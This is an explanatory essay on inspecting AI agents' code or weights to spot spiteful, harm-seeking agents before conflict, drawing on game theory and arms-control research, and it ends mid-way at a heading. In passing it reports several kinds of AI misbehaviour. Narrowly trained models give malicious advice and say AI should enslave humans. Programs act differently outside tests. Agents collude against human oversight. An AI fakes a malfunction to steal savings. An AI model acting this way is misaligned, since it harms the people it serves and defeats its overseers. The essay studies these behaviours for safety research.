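# Inspecting AI agents to detect harm-seekers before conflict

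## What harm-seeking agents are and what inspection can show

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals with some independence, for instance by negotiating, trading or writing code for somebody. Agents with clashing goals may come into conflict, and most researchers who study such conflict assume that each side fights for what it can win. A harm-seeking agent also values conflict or others' losses for their own sake, so it may still have a reason to attack when offered a deal that would satisfy a merely selfish agent.

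Unlike a person or a state, an AI agent is software, so another party can, at least in principle, copy its code, the numerical weights of its neural network and the internal states it passes through while working, and study them before deciding how to treat it. If agents or their owners could inspect one another like this, likely targets might recognise a harm-seeker early and refuse to deal with it, restrict it or strike first. But inspection also reveals the inspected agent's weaknesses to an adversary, and a harm-seeker may be able to look harmless. Hardly anyone has written about how the benefit compares with these risks. The nearest arguments come from game theory, the study of arms control, evolutionary models of preferences and the auditing of AI models, and many of them concern states or firms.

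### Spite and its relatives

Much of the work on spite in AI comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to reduce the risk of powerful AI causing suffering on an astronomical scale. The group's working definition comes from *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), which calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. An agent with an intrinsic motive wants the others to lose out even if nothing else comes of it. A firm that ruins a competitor to get its customers is therefore not spiteful, and neither is a state that punishes a broken treaty to discourage the next breach.

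The words "under some conditions" cover several kinds of agent. An agent with generalised spite values frustrating anybody's preferences. A vengeful agent values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent with group-specific spite values frustrating the preferences of a particular group. Macé and colleagues observe that a general wish to seriously harm others is rare in humans, whereas the wish to punish wrongdoers is very common, and hostility to outgroups seems to have played a large role in genocides. If AI systems resemble humans in this respect, which is uncertain, a harm-seeking agent is more likely to value harm only in response to perceived wrongs or against a particular group. This would make detection harder, since a vengeful agent that nobody has yet wronged behaves like any other agent.

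In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes two extreme cases. A purely spiteful agent acts as though it were minimising another agent's utility, a measure of how well things go by the other agent's own standards. An unforgiving agent that doesn't get the settlement it prefers would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept any other. Clifton finds both extremes unlikely at first glance and places them at the far end of a spectrum of "conflict-prone preferences", which also includes an appetite for risk.

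An agent with a conflict-valuing preference places a positive value on fighting itself, whatever the fight wins or destroys. Unlike a risk-lover, who tolerates the chance of war for the sake of a prize, this agent would give up part of the prize to have the war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier empirical work concentrated on suffering that results from conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers motives to create suffering outside conflict, with more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. For example, a sadistic agent might mistreat those already in its power without ever starting a fight with an equal.

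### How training might produce spite

Nobody needs to build a spiteful agent on purpose. Macé and colleagues list four routes by which ordinary machine learning might select for one:

- Spite can serve as a commitment device. Other agents give way to an agent that they believe will bear large costs in a conflict, so training that rewards getting one's way may favour a real willingness to bear them.
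- Spite can be a direct proxy for reward. If developers keep only the highest scorer in a group, dragging the others down improves an agent's chances just as raising its own score does.
- An agent can pick spite up from people, by imitating or inferring the preferences of humans who retaliate even when retaliation gains them nothing.
- Spite can come from other failures of generalisation, where a small or useful tendency in training grows into something else outside it. Human revenge, which often goes well past what deterrence would require, may be an example.

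A toy case shows how harshness could survive training unnoticed. Suppose a population of agents settles into cooperation sustained by a "grim trigger", the rule of cooperating until the other side defects and then punishing it forever. The threat keeps every agent from defecting, so the punishment never happens during training and training can't correct it.

Evidence on the four routes is thin. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported a study of whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, generalises to spitefulness. It had not yet published the work. There is better, though indirect, evidence for generalisation failures. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained language models only to write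 insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases. Narrow training can therefore produce a disposition that appears in very different contexts. The experiment did not isolate spite, so it does not show whether spite generalises in this way.

Selfishness is easier to produce than spite and easy to mistake for it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning among several language-model agents makes them opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial models. Opportunistic agents harm others, but they have no reason to continue once the harm stops benefiting them.

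### Why fighting is wasteful, and why it happens anyway

The standard analysis of why rational parties fight, Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), is about states. It starts from the fact that war leaves both sides with losses, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war ends in. Conflict-valuing agents fall under an exception that Fearon allowed but set aside, for states that enjoy fighting "as a consumption good".

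Suppose two agents, A and B, must divide 100 units of a resource. If they fight, each expects to end up with 30, and the fight destroys the other 40. If both are self-interested, they should prefer any split that gives each more than 30. The bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, therefore runs from 30 to 70 for A's share.

Fearon argued that two problems, private information and weak commitment, can still stop rational states from finding a deal inside that range. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms, so talk alone may not settle who would back down. Commitment is weak when nobody can enforce a promise. Suppose A agrees to an even split today but will be strong enough next year to cut B down to 20. B has little reason to trust A's promise not to do so,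 and does better to fight now for an expected 30. Clifton applies both mechanisms to advanced AI and adds miscoordination, in which each side may bind itself in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

### What harm-seeking adds

Now let A be spiteful. Its utility is its own share minus *s* times B's share, where the spite weight *s* measures how much A values one unit of B's loss relative to one unit of its own gain. A fight is worth 30 − 30*s* to A. A settlement that gives A the share *x* is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*). Setting the second at least equal to the first and solving for *x*, A accepts only if

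*x* ≥ (30 + 70*s*) / (1 + *s*).

B, if it has no spite of its own, will still concede anything up to 70.

| Spite weight *s* | Least share A accepts | Width of bargaining range, B not spiteful | Width of bargaining range, B equally spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | 8 | none |

If B is not spiteful, the width of the range is 40/(1 + *s*), which shrinks as A's spite grows but never reaches zero. B can concede until it holds only 30, which is what a fight would leave it. A then gets the same loss to B that a fight would bring, plus the 40 units that a fight would have destroyed. The range closes only in the limit of pure spite, where the extra 40 doesn't matter to A because it cares about nothing except B's loss.

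Spite on both sides is much worse than spite on one side. If A and B have the same spite weight *s*, the range closes once *s* exceeds 1. If their weights differ, it closes once the product of the two exceeds 1. For example, if A's weight is 4, the range closes when B's is above a quarter. Past attacks could make a target vengeful enough to have a weight that high.

A taste for fighting can rule out a deal even if only one side has it. Suppose A has no spite but gains *v* from the fight itself. A then demands at least 30 + *v*, while B still concedes at most 70, so no deal is possible once *v* exceeds 40, the amount the fight destroys. An unforgiving A that insists on a share of 80 also rules out a deal, even if it has no spite and doesn't enjoy fighting.

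These results rest on the simple assumptions that the agents can divide the stake as finely as they like, have linear utilities, and know each other's preferences. Dropping the last assumption shows why a narrower bargaining range is dangerous even when some deals would still be acceptable to both agents. Suppose B can make only one offer and does not know whether A is self-interested and would accept 30, or has a spite weight of 1 and needs 50. Offering 50 is safe and leaves B with 50. Offering 30 leaves B with 70 if A is self-interested, but leads to a fight, worth 30 to B, if A is spiteful. If B puts the chance of spite at 40 per cent, the low offer is worth 54 on average, so B makes it and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

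If B had known A's preferences, it would have offered the spiteful A its 50 and prevented that war (here A's spite wins it a larger share, as the commitment-device route predicts). If A instead gains 50 from fighting, no deal exists, and B can use the same knowledge only to prepare. Inspection can therefore improve the bargain with moderately spiteful agents, but it can serve only as a warning about agents whose preferences leave no bargaining range.

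### Agents that can read one another

Game theorists study mutual inspection through program games, in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs an action. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", the programs cooperate. Neither player gains by switching, because the other player's program would then defect, so the pair is called a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates a general result that program equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to. Requiring an exact copy is fragile, so Critch,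 Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, examined programs that reason about each other instead. One of them defects unless it finds a formal proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit that program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Readable programs thus address both of Fearon's problems, since the code shows what an agent will do and commits the agent to doing it. They cannot produce a settlement when the bargaining range is empty. Each agent's payoffs in these theorems already include any spite or love of fighting.

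*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models degrees of access to an opponent's program, from none to full. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so it carries no information. With partial transparency, an agent may know that the opponent comes from the same family of models, or may have questioned it as a black box, seeing only inputs and outputs. With full transparency, it knows the exact program. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a danger because their cooperating agents represent AI systems colluding against human oversight.

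The most useful idea from Duclaux and colleagues for detecting harm-seekers is the undetectable deviation. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. The opponent cannot reward or punish a difference it cannot see. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players have this freedom, the stable outcomes in pure strategies are exactly those of the ordinary game, as if neither player had inspected the other's program. Their example is black-box testing, where a tester sees how a program behaves on the test inputs, but the program can behave differently on any other input. Tests can therefore deter bad conduct only if the program cannot distinguish them from real situations.

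White-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, removes that gap, because the weights govern behaviour on every input. But an inspector can have the internals without understanding them. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They set it against an opponent whose entire code is an instruction to defect, and the program has full access to that code. With a limit of ten characters per proof, the program cannot write a proof of even this obvious fact, so it cooperates and its opponent takes advantage. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Clifton raises the same difficulty for very complex AI systems, whose willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that nobody can discover it without running expensive simulations of what the system would do.

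### Reading a type and predicting a choice

An agent's type is its lasting preferences, as opposed to its choice on one occasion. The programs in Critch and colleagues' paper look for a proof that a particular opponent will cooperate with them in a particular game. That is enough for a single transaction, since even a spiteful agent will keep the deal if there is a proof that it will. An early warning has to be about type, because the danger lies in situations that have not come up yet. If type lasts, it is also more useful to know than a single choice. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable than the rest of an agent's policy, because agents will generally work to preserve them.

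It is easy to misjudge an agent's type from its choices, as one of the few direct experiments shows. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) had eight language models allocate points between themselves and a peer model. One set of options offered 5 points for the model and 7 for the peer, or 4 and 1, or 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. A self-interested model would take the first option. A model that takes the second gives up one point to lower the peer's score by six, which maximises the utility function above when the spite weight is between one sixth and two thirds. Some models gave up points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others maximised their own score. When asked directly, models mostly denied any tendency to sacrifice points in this way.

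This looks like a measurement of spite, but the experimenters had also told the models whether they were ahead of the peer or behind it. A model that treated the exercise as a contest and wanted only to win could make the same spiteful choices without wishing to harm anyone afterward, so the choices don't show whether a model is a harm-seeker.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives some reason to think that language models have a type for an inspector to find. It tested 20 models by making them choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose, and found stable dispositions, such as an aversion to tedium. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These were preferences about work, and a preference for harm might be organised quite differently, but the trend suggests that more capable agents will have a more definite type.

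An agent's type also doesn't determine what it will choose. The A with a spite weight of 1 is a harm-seeker by definition, but it will still live in peace with a B that offers it 55. To predict an attack, an inspector needs to know the agent's preferences, what it could win, what it expects to lose in a fight, and what it believes about its target. If the agent has an explicitly written utility function, Clifton can at least state the problem clearly, as proving how much value that function assigns to conflict relative to peace. A neural network has no line of code that specifies *s* or *v*, so an inspector has to infer them.

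Inspection therefore protects a target only if three steps all succeed. First, the target must look at the agent, which requires enough access and a way to make sure that the program it inspects is the one that will run. Second, it must classify the agent by type based on what it sees, and it may pass a harm-seeker or condemn a harmless agent (a false alarm). Third, it must respond while a response still helps. It can offer terms that a moderately spiteful agent will accept or, where no such terms exist, use exclusion (refusing to deal with the agent), containment (restricting what the agent can do) or pre-emption (attacking it first).

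## The case for inspection as early warning

A harm-seeker waiting for a good moment to attack can keep every agreement until then, so anyone who judges it by its conduct will think it harmless. But the cause of a later attack may already be in its code or weights, and an inspector who found that cause would give the target time to respond. The value of this warning depends partly on what targets could learn without inspecting the agent.

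### How late behaviour reveals a hostile type

Scholars of international relations have long argued about the same problem in states. Mitzen (2006) points out in *Ontological Security in World Politics* that a greedy state might lie low and even appease its neighbours, while a state that only wants to be safe might act aggressively out of fear.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a model of the problem by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Two players meet twice, and each time both choose to cooperate or defect. Each player is either benign or hostile and doesn't know which the other is. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. A hostile player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it defects while the other cooperates. Players of either type lose 1 if they cooperate while the other defects, and get 0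 if both defect. The payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by a weight, so it can matter less than the second.

If little is at stake in the first meeting and the players are fairly trusting, hostile players cooperate in it and then exploit their partners in the second, where more is at stake. Nobody can therefore tell from cooperation in the first meeting whether a player is hostile.

Kydd found that intermediate stakes can solve this problem. They are high enough that hostile players won't pass up an immediate gain, but low enough that benign players will still risk cooperating, so anyone who cooperates shows that it is benign. Kydd showed that such a range of stakes exists however little the players trust each other at the start, though it can be narrow. With the payoffs above, if a benign player thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other is benign too, the first meeting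 must matter between 50 and 100 per cent as much as the second. If the chance is 10 per cent, the first meeting must matter between 20 and 25 per cent as much.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Benign players identified one another best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was far smaller than in the theory. Players remained considerably uncertain even after the most credible signals, and low initial trust substantially reduced cooperation between two benign players.

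Behaviour can therefore distinguish types of agent, but only if someone sets the stakes about right, and even then a hostile agent reveals itself by exploiting its partner. An inspector who could read an agent's type from its internals wouldn't have to let it exploit someone first.

### A trust game with inspection

The best worked example of what inspection can achieve comes from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023). In it, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000.

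Alice can trust Bobble, the AI, or walk away. If she trusts it, Bobble gets $150,000 by defecting and only $25,000 by cooperating, so she has good reason to expect a theft. In every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, Alice walks away and both sides get nothing.

Now suppose Bobble shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and learn whether it will cooperate. The AI either can't tell that it is in a sandbox or can't act on that knowledge. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are then as follows.

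| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Inspect, then trust only a cooperative AI | Alice 18, Bobble 25 | Alice −7, Bobble 0 |
| Walk away | 0 each | 0 each |

If Alice always inspected, Bobble would never defect, and she would be paying $7,000 for an inspection that told her nothing new. But if she stopped inspecting, Bobble would start defecting again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. Inspecting costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever Bobble would have defected, so she is indifferent when Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Bobble gets a certain 25 by cooperating, or 150 by defecting if Alice doesn't inspect, so it is indifferent when she skips the inspection one time in six. She therefore inspects with probability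 5/6.

Both sides do much better than before. Alice gains $16,250 on average, which is 93 per cent of $25,000, less the cost of inspecting. Bobble gains $25,000. Alice still loses her savings about 1.2 per cent of the time, when Bobble defects and she hasn't checked.

Alice doesn't inspect more often as inspection gets cheaper. If the price falls to $1,000, she still inspects five times in six, because Bobble's payoffs haven't changed and that rate still keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble's rate of defection, however, falls from 7 per cent to 1 per cent.

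Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the side that might be inspected. In nearly all such games, if the inspection fee is low enough, there is an equilibrium that both sides strictly prefer to anything they could reach without inspection. But the old equilibrium can also remain, so making inspection possible doesn't ensure that anybody uses it. If Alice expects Bobble to defect more than 72 per cent of the time, inspecting isn't worth the fee and she walks away. Bobble then loses nothing by planning to defect, which confirms her expectation.

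### Harm-seekers that inspection cannot deter

Bobble is an opportunist, and it mostly stops stealing when inspection makes theft unprofitable. A harm-seeker has its motive whether or not anyone inspects it. Inspection may lead it to wait or pick another victim but can't make it harmless, so the most Alice can do is identify harm-seekers and refuse them.

To adapt the game to this case, suppose a share *q* of the AIs on offer are harm-seekers that always defect, and the rest always cooperate. (This is the extreme case, since a moderately spiteful agent would accept a good enough offer.) Alice can't tell from the outside which type an AI is, but she can pay $7,000 for an inspection that classifies it without error. This inspection has to identify the AI's type, whereas the original one only predicted what the AI would do in the deal at hand.

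In thousands of dollars, blind trust is worth 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q* to Alice, or 25 − 125*q*. Inspecting is worth 25(1 − *q*) − 7, or 18 − 25*q*, and walking away is worth nothing.

| Share of harm-seekers | Blind trust | Inspect | Alice's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.5 | 17.5 | Trust |
| 7% | 16.25 | 16.25 | Trust or inspect |
| 10% | 12.5 | 15.5 | Inspect |
| 20% | 0 | 13 | Inspect |
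| 40% | −25 | 8 | Inspect |
| 72% | −65 | 0 | Inspect or walk away |
| 80% | −75 | −2 | Walk away |

Inspecting is better than blind trust when *q* is above 7 per cent, and better than walking away when *q* is below 72 per cent. Its advantage is largest at 20 per cent, where it is worth $13,000 more than either alternative. When harm-seekers are rarer than that, Alice would otherwise have trusted everyone, and inspection saves her from thefts. When they are more common, she would otherwise have dealt with nobody, and inspection lets her deal with the harmless AIs. Each harmless AI then earns its owner $25,000 instead of nothing, so inspection benefits harmless AIs as well as potential targets.

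The 7 per cent figure means something different in each version of the game. In the original, inspection holds defection down to 7 per cent, and the rate would fall further if inspection took fewer resources. In the reworked game, *q* describes the population Alice faces, and her inspections don't change it. She also has no reason to randomise, so she inspects either every AI or none.

A realistic population might contain both harm-seekers and opportunists like Bobble. If harm-seekers make up less than 7 per cent of it, there is an equilibrium in which Alice again inspects five times in six and just enough opportunists defect to bring total defection up to 7 per cent. Her average gain is still $16,250, and one harm-seeker in six gets through. If harm-seekers make up between 7 and 72 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which she inspects every time, so no opportunist defects and she turns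 every harm-seeker away. A target that inspects only often enough to deter opportunists will therefore let some harm-seekers through.

The case for inspection is much stronger when the possible loss is larger. Let *q* be the share of AIs that are harm-seekers. If honest dealing is worth *g* to Alice, betrayal costs her *L* and inspection costs *c*, then inspecting is better than blind trust when *q* is above *c*/*L*, and better than walking away when *q* is below 1 − *c*/*g*. Suppose a harm-seeker could cost her $10 million instead of $100,000. She should then inspect if more than 7 AIs in 10,000 are harm-seekers. If she couldn't inspect, she would have to refuse every AI once about 1 in 400 was a harm-seeker. The Center on Long-Term Risk's observation that a general wish to seriously harm others is rare in humans is therefore a weak argument against inspecting AI agents if a single one could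 do enough damage.

These figures depend on inspection never making a mistake, on its fee being the only cost, and on Alice avoiding all harm by walking away. If a harm-seeker can attack a target that refuses to deal with it, walking away is less attractive, and a warning is worth more if the target can use it to prepare a defence.

### Why harmless agents might open themselves to inspection

So far Alice has paid for the inspection, but the owners of harmless AIs have a reason to arrange it themselves. If 40 per cent of AIs are harm-seekers and Alice can't check, she won't deal with any of them. The owner of a harmless AI would pay $7,000 to prove it is harmless and earn $25,000. Once owners of harmless AIs do this, Alice can refuse every AI without proof.

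The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the general version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981 articles about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Jiang (2023), in *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, explains Grossman's reasoning with the example of a manager who wants to sell a firm at the highest price. The firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the manager knows the value, but can disclose it in a form that buyers can verify.

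1. If no manager discloses anything, buyers pay the average value, 1/2.
2. Managers of firms worth more than 1/2 would do better to disclose, and they do.
3. Buyers now realise that a silent manager's firm is worth between 0 and 1/2, so they pay only 1/4 for it.
4. Managers of firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 now gain by disclosing, which lowers the price of a silent manager's firm to 1/8.

The process continues until only the worst firms have nothing to gain from disclosure. Buyers then know the value of every firm, although nobody forced managers to reveal anything.

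The same reasoning applies if the firms are AI agents with spite weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in equal numbers, and targets offer better terms to less spiteful agents. If every agent keeps quiet, targets treat each one as having the average weight, 1.5, so the agents with weights of 0 and 1 gain by proving their weights. Targets then assume an average of 2.5 for the silent agents, so those with a weight of 2 also come forward. Only the most spiteful agents stay silent, which identifies them. Because the other agents' proofs reveal the harm-seekers, no inspector has to find the harmful motive, and the harm-seekers never have to consent to an inspection.

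Clifton applies the argument to advanced AI, where the private information is an agent's ability and willingness to fight. Clifton warns that the conditions for unravelling don't always hold, even where disclosure is feasible. Agents must be able to prove their type, targets must know they can, and proof must cost little or nothing. Cost matters most when harm-seekers are rare. If only 2 per cent of AIs are harm-seekers, Alice may trust the ones that keep quiet, and a harmless AI's owner would then waste $7,000 on a proof.

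Harmless agents also don't always want targets to know they are harmless. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, B would offer A more if it knew that A was spiteful. Spiteful agents then gain by proving their type, and targets take silence as a sign that an agent isn't spiteful. Unravelling still reveals the agents' types in this case, as long as every agent knows which type the target will reward. An agent that can't tell whether proof of spite will bring a better offer or a pre-emptive strike may prefer to stay silent.

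People disclose less than the theory predicts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) notes that firms don't volunteer everything that bears on their value, that defendants often choose silence, and that politicians don't always release their tax returns, even though audiences often suspect those who keep quiet. A target that attacked every silent agent would therefore attack some that had innocent reasons for silence. A safer response would be to ask for an inspection, or to keep the stakes low until one has taken place.

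### Openness between states

Unravelling depends on agents that choose to reveal themselves. Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that the openness that comes from how a state is built helps security seekers recognise one another. Security seekers are states that want only to be safe, unlike greedy states, which want what others have.

Recognition would solve the security dilemma, in which states that wish each other no harm end up in conflict because neither can be sure of the other. In Kydd's model, a benign state in a single meeting does better to cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to be benign. If two benign states each put that chance at 40 per cent, both defect and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. Inspection can therefore stop harmless agents from fighting each other by mistake, as well as catch harm-seekers.

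Urban, surveying explanations for why liberal democracies rarely fight one another, lists Kydd among several scholars who point to transparency. Open decision-making, divided government and a free press let outsiders see what such a state is trying to do. This can reassure other states that its intentions are benign, or show them when it is really prepared to fight. A greedy state with the same institutions would have trouble hiding its aims. Kydd was writing about states, but readable internals could also reveal an AI agent's intentions, perhaps better, because an inspector would examine the machinery that makes the decisions rather than press reports about it.

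In formal work on the security dilemma, Kydd concluded that tragic conflicts between security seekers are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) shows that this need not be true when the parties meet repeatedly. One side may misread a peaceful act as hostile without the other knowing. The two then hold different beliefs about what has happened, and a single mistake can lead to a long or even permanent conflict. Such conflicts can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misreading any one act falls towards zero.

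This weakens the case for watching an agent's actions more closely, but it arguably strengthens the case for inspecting its internals to learn its type. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models, a misread act does damage because it looks like evidence that the other side is a bad type. A target that already knew the other agent's type from inspection would have much less reason to draw that conclusion. Mitzen argues that states in a long rivalry can become so attached to it that they prefer conflict to cooperation and can no longer take in evidence that the other side wants peace. If AI agents can change in the same way, which nobody has shown, inspection would do the most good before a rivalry has set in.

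The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can read each other's intentions at all. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015), he argues that even in open democracies only a handful of people know the plans for using force, and they can keep those plans secret or lie about them. Knowing a state's goals wouldn't reveal its intentions either, because a state that seeks security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Intentions also change when new leaders arrive or the balance of power shifts. Kydd and three other scholars replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

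Rosato's point about secrecy is weaker for AI agents, at least if the inspector has the actual weights and can understand them. An agent has no inner circle making plans outside its software, although its owners do. The point about goals applies fully to AI. Finding no spite in an agent rules out one reason for an attack, but an agent that wishes nobody harm may still strike first out of fear. Change may be an even bigger problem for AI than for states, because a government takes years to replace, while an owner can retrain or replace an agent soon after the inspector leaves. A target that relies on inspection for early warning would therefore have to inspect the agent again after every update.

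## The case that exposure costs more than detection saves

In the trust game, Alice studied Bobble's AI and showed Bobble nothing in return. When agents inspect each other, each must also reveal itself, and a target may be revealing itself to the harm-seeker it is trying to detect. The code or weights that reveal an agent's motives may also reveal its reserves, the attacks it would fail to notice, and the most it would concede to avoid a fight. The exposure cost of inspection is the expected loss from showing an adversary one's weaknesses. Its detection value is the expected loss that targets avoid by identifying a harm-seeker in time. The case against inspection is that the exposure cost exceeds the detection value.

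The worry that exposure can do more harm than good predates AI agents. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Aftergood (2006) reports Kristin Lord's argument that information about other states' military capabilities may reveal weakness and encourage the strong to attack the weak. Lord adds that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, which openness can't resolve.

### What a harm-seeker gains from a known weakness

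In the earlier example, A and B divide 100 units and each expects 30 from a fight. Suppose that A inspects B and finds a way to leave B with only 10 after a fight, while A would still get 30. If A is self-interested, it is no more willing to fight than before. But if A has a spite weight of 1, a fight is now worth 20 to it instead of 0, and the smallest share it will accept rises from 50 to 60. B will accept this because a fight would now leave it with 10, so exposure has reduced B's share by 10 units without a fight.

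If A enjoys fighting so much that no deal is possible, the weakness makes the coming attack worse, and B loses 20 more units. A self-interested A can also gain from what it learned by using the threat to demand a larger share. Only a harm-seeker has a reason to do the extra damage for its own sake.

Software makes this kind of learning easier. Alice ran Bobble's AI in a sandbox to see whether it would cooperate. A harm-seeker with a copy of its target could run it repeatedly, lowering its offers until it found the worst terms the target would accept, or trying attacks until one worked. The target might never find out, and the harm-seeker would still have the copy after the inspection ended.

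### Transparent enough and secure enough

The most exact account of the harm from exposure concerns states and their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit arms, even when doing so would save them a great deal of money, because of a transparency-security tradeoff, in which inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors in.

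In their model, A and B bargain repeatedly over a disputed resource. B can try to arm, and A can respond with war or some other costly action, such as an arms build-up. If B doesn't allow monitoring, A has to rely on spies and satellites. If B allows it, A is more likely to detect an attempt to arm, but A may also do better in a war and B worse.

A deal without inspection is possible if and only if

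δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

- τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt to arm while B is closed.
- λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period. Everyone can see when it has.
- *k* is what an attempt costs B.
- δ is how much the next period counts relative to this one.
- *W* is what B would get from a war once armed, and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses before then.
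- *S* is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total value of peace minus what the two sides would get if the deal collapsed.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that B loses that reward by cheating. Better detection raises the left-hand side. A has to watch more closely when arming is quicker or the weapons would shift the balance of power further.

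If spies and satellites aren't good enough, B has to allow inspections. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter B from cheating without leaving B so exposed that A would rather attack than keep the deal.

Some invented numbers show how the requirements interact. Suppose all future use of the resource is worth 100 and δ is 0.9. A war now would give A 50 and B 20, while an armed B would get 80. Trying to arm reduces B's payoff by 9 and succeeds half the time. Without a deal, A attacks at once. A deal must therefore give A at least 50, leaving B at most 50, and the formula then requires a detection rate of at least one third. Suppose also that A can detect only 20 per cent of attempts from outside, and that each extra 10 percentage points of detection shifts some of the value of a war from B to A.

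| War value shifted per extra 10 points | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is secure | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| 3 | No level is enough | 53% | No |

Exposure makes both requirements harder to meet. As A's prospects in a war improve, the deal has to give A more, which leaves less to reward B, and a smaller reward deters cheating only if A watches more closely. Once an attack on an exposed B is worth more than 60 to A, no division of the resource satisfies both sides, because either A gets too little to refrain from attacking or B gets so little that it would do better to expel the inspectors and arm. In the last row, exposure grows so fast that even perfect detection wouldn't deter B, and B couldn't safely allow detection above 53 per cent anyway.

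In Coe and Vaynman's model, B stays closed only because openness would weaken it in a conflict. It isn't hiding a plan to arm, because everyone already knows that B will arm when there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman also extend the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other. In that version, if the tradeoff is too severe for either state, neither can get a deal.

### If one side values conflict

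The model assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't fundamentally change their results, but would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished. The assumption matters a great deal for harm-seekers, because an inspector who tries to read an agent's preferences from its weights could more easily raise a false alarm than one who counts missiles.

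The other assumption is that conflict always destroys value overall. The most hopeful result depends on it: if monitoring reveals nothing except compliance, some level of monitoring will always make a deal possible. Suppose instead that A gains *v* from the fight itself. The surplus *S* shrinks by *v* and, as in the simpler bargain, no deal is possible once *v* exceeds what the fight destroys. The fight destroys 30 in the numerical example, but B can arm so fast that a *v* above 10 rules out a deal even with no exposure. With no exposure, a *v* of 5 raises the detection needed from 33 to 60 per cent. It also lowers the exposure that a deal can survive from 10 units of war value to 5.

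Coe and Vaynman also assume that openness never makes a war more destructive, because a better-informed attacker can win with less destruction. That is reasonable for a state that wants territory, but a spiteful attacker may use the same information to do more damage.

### Iraq's refusal

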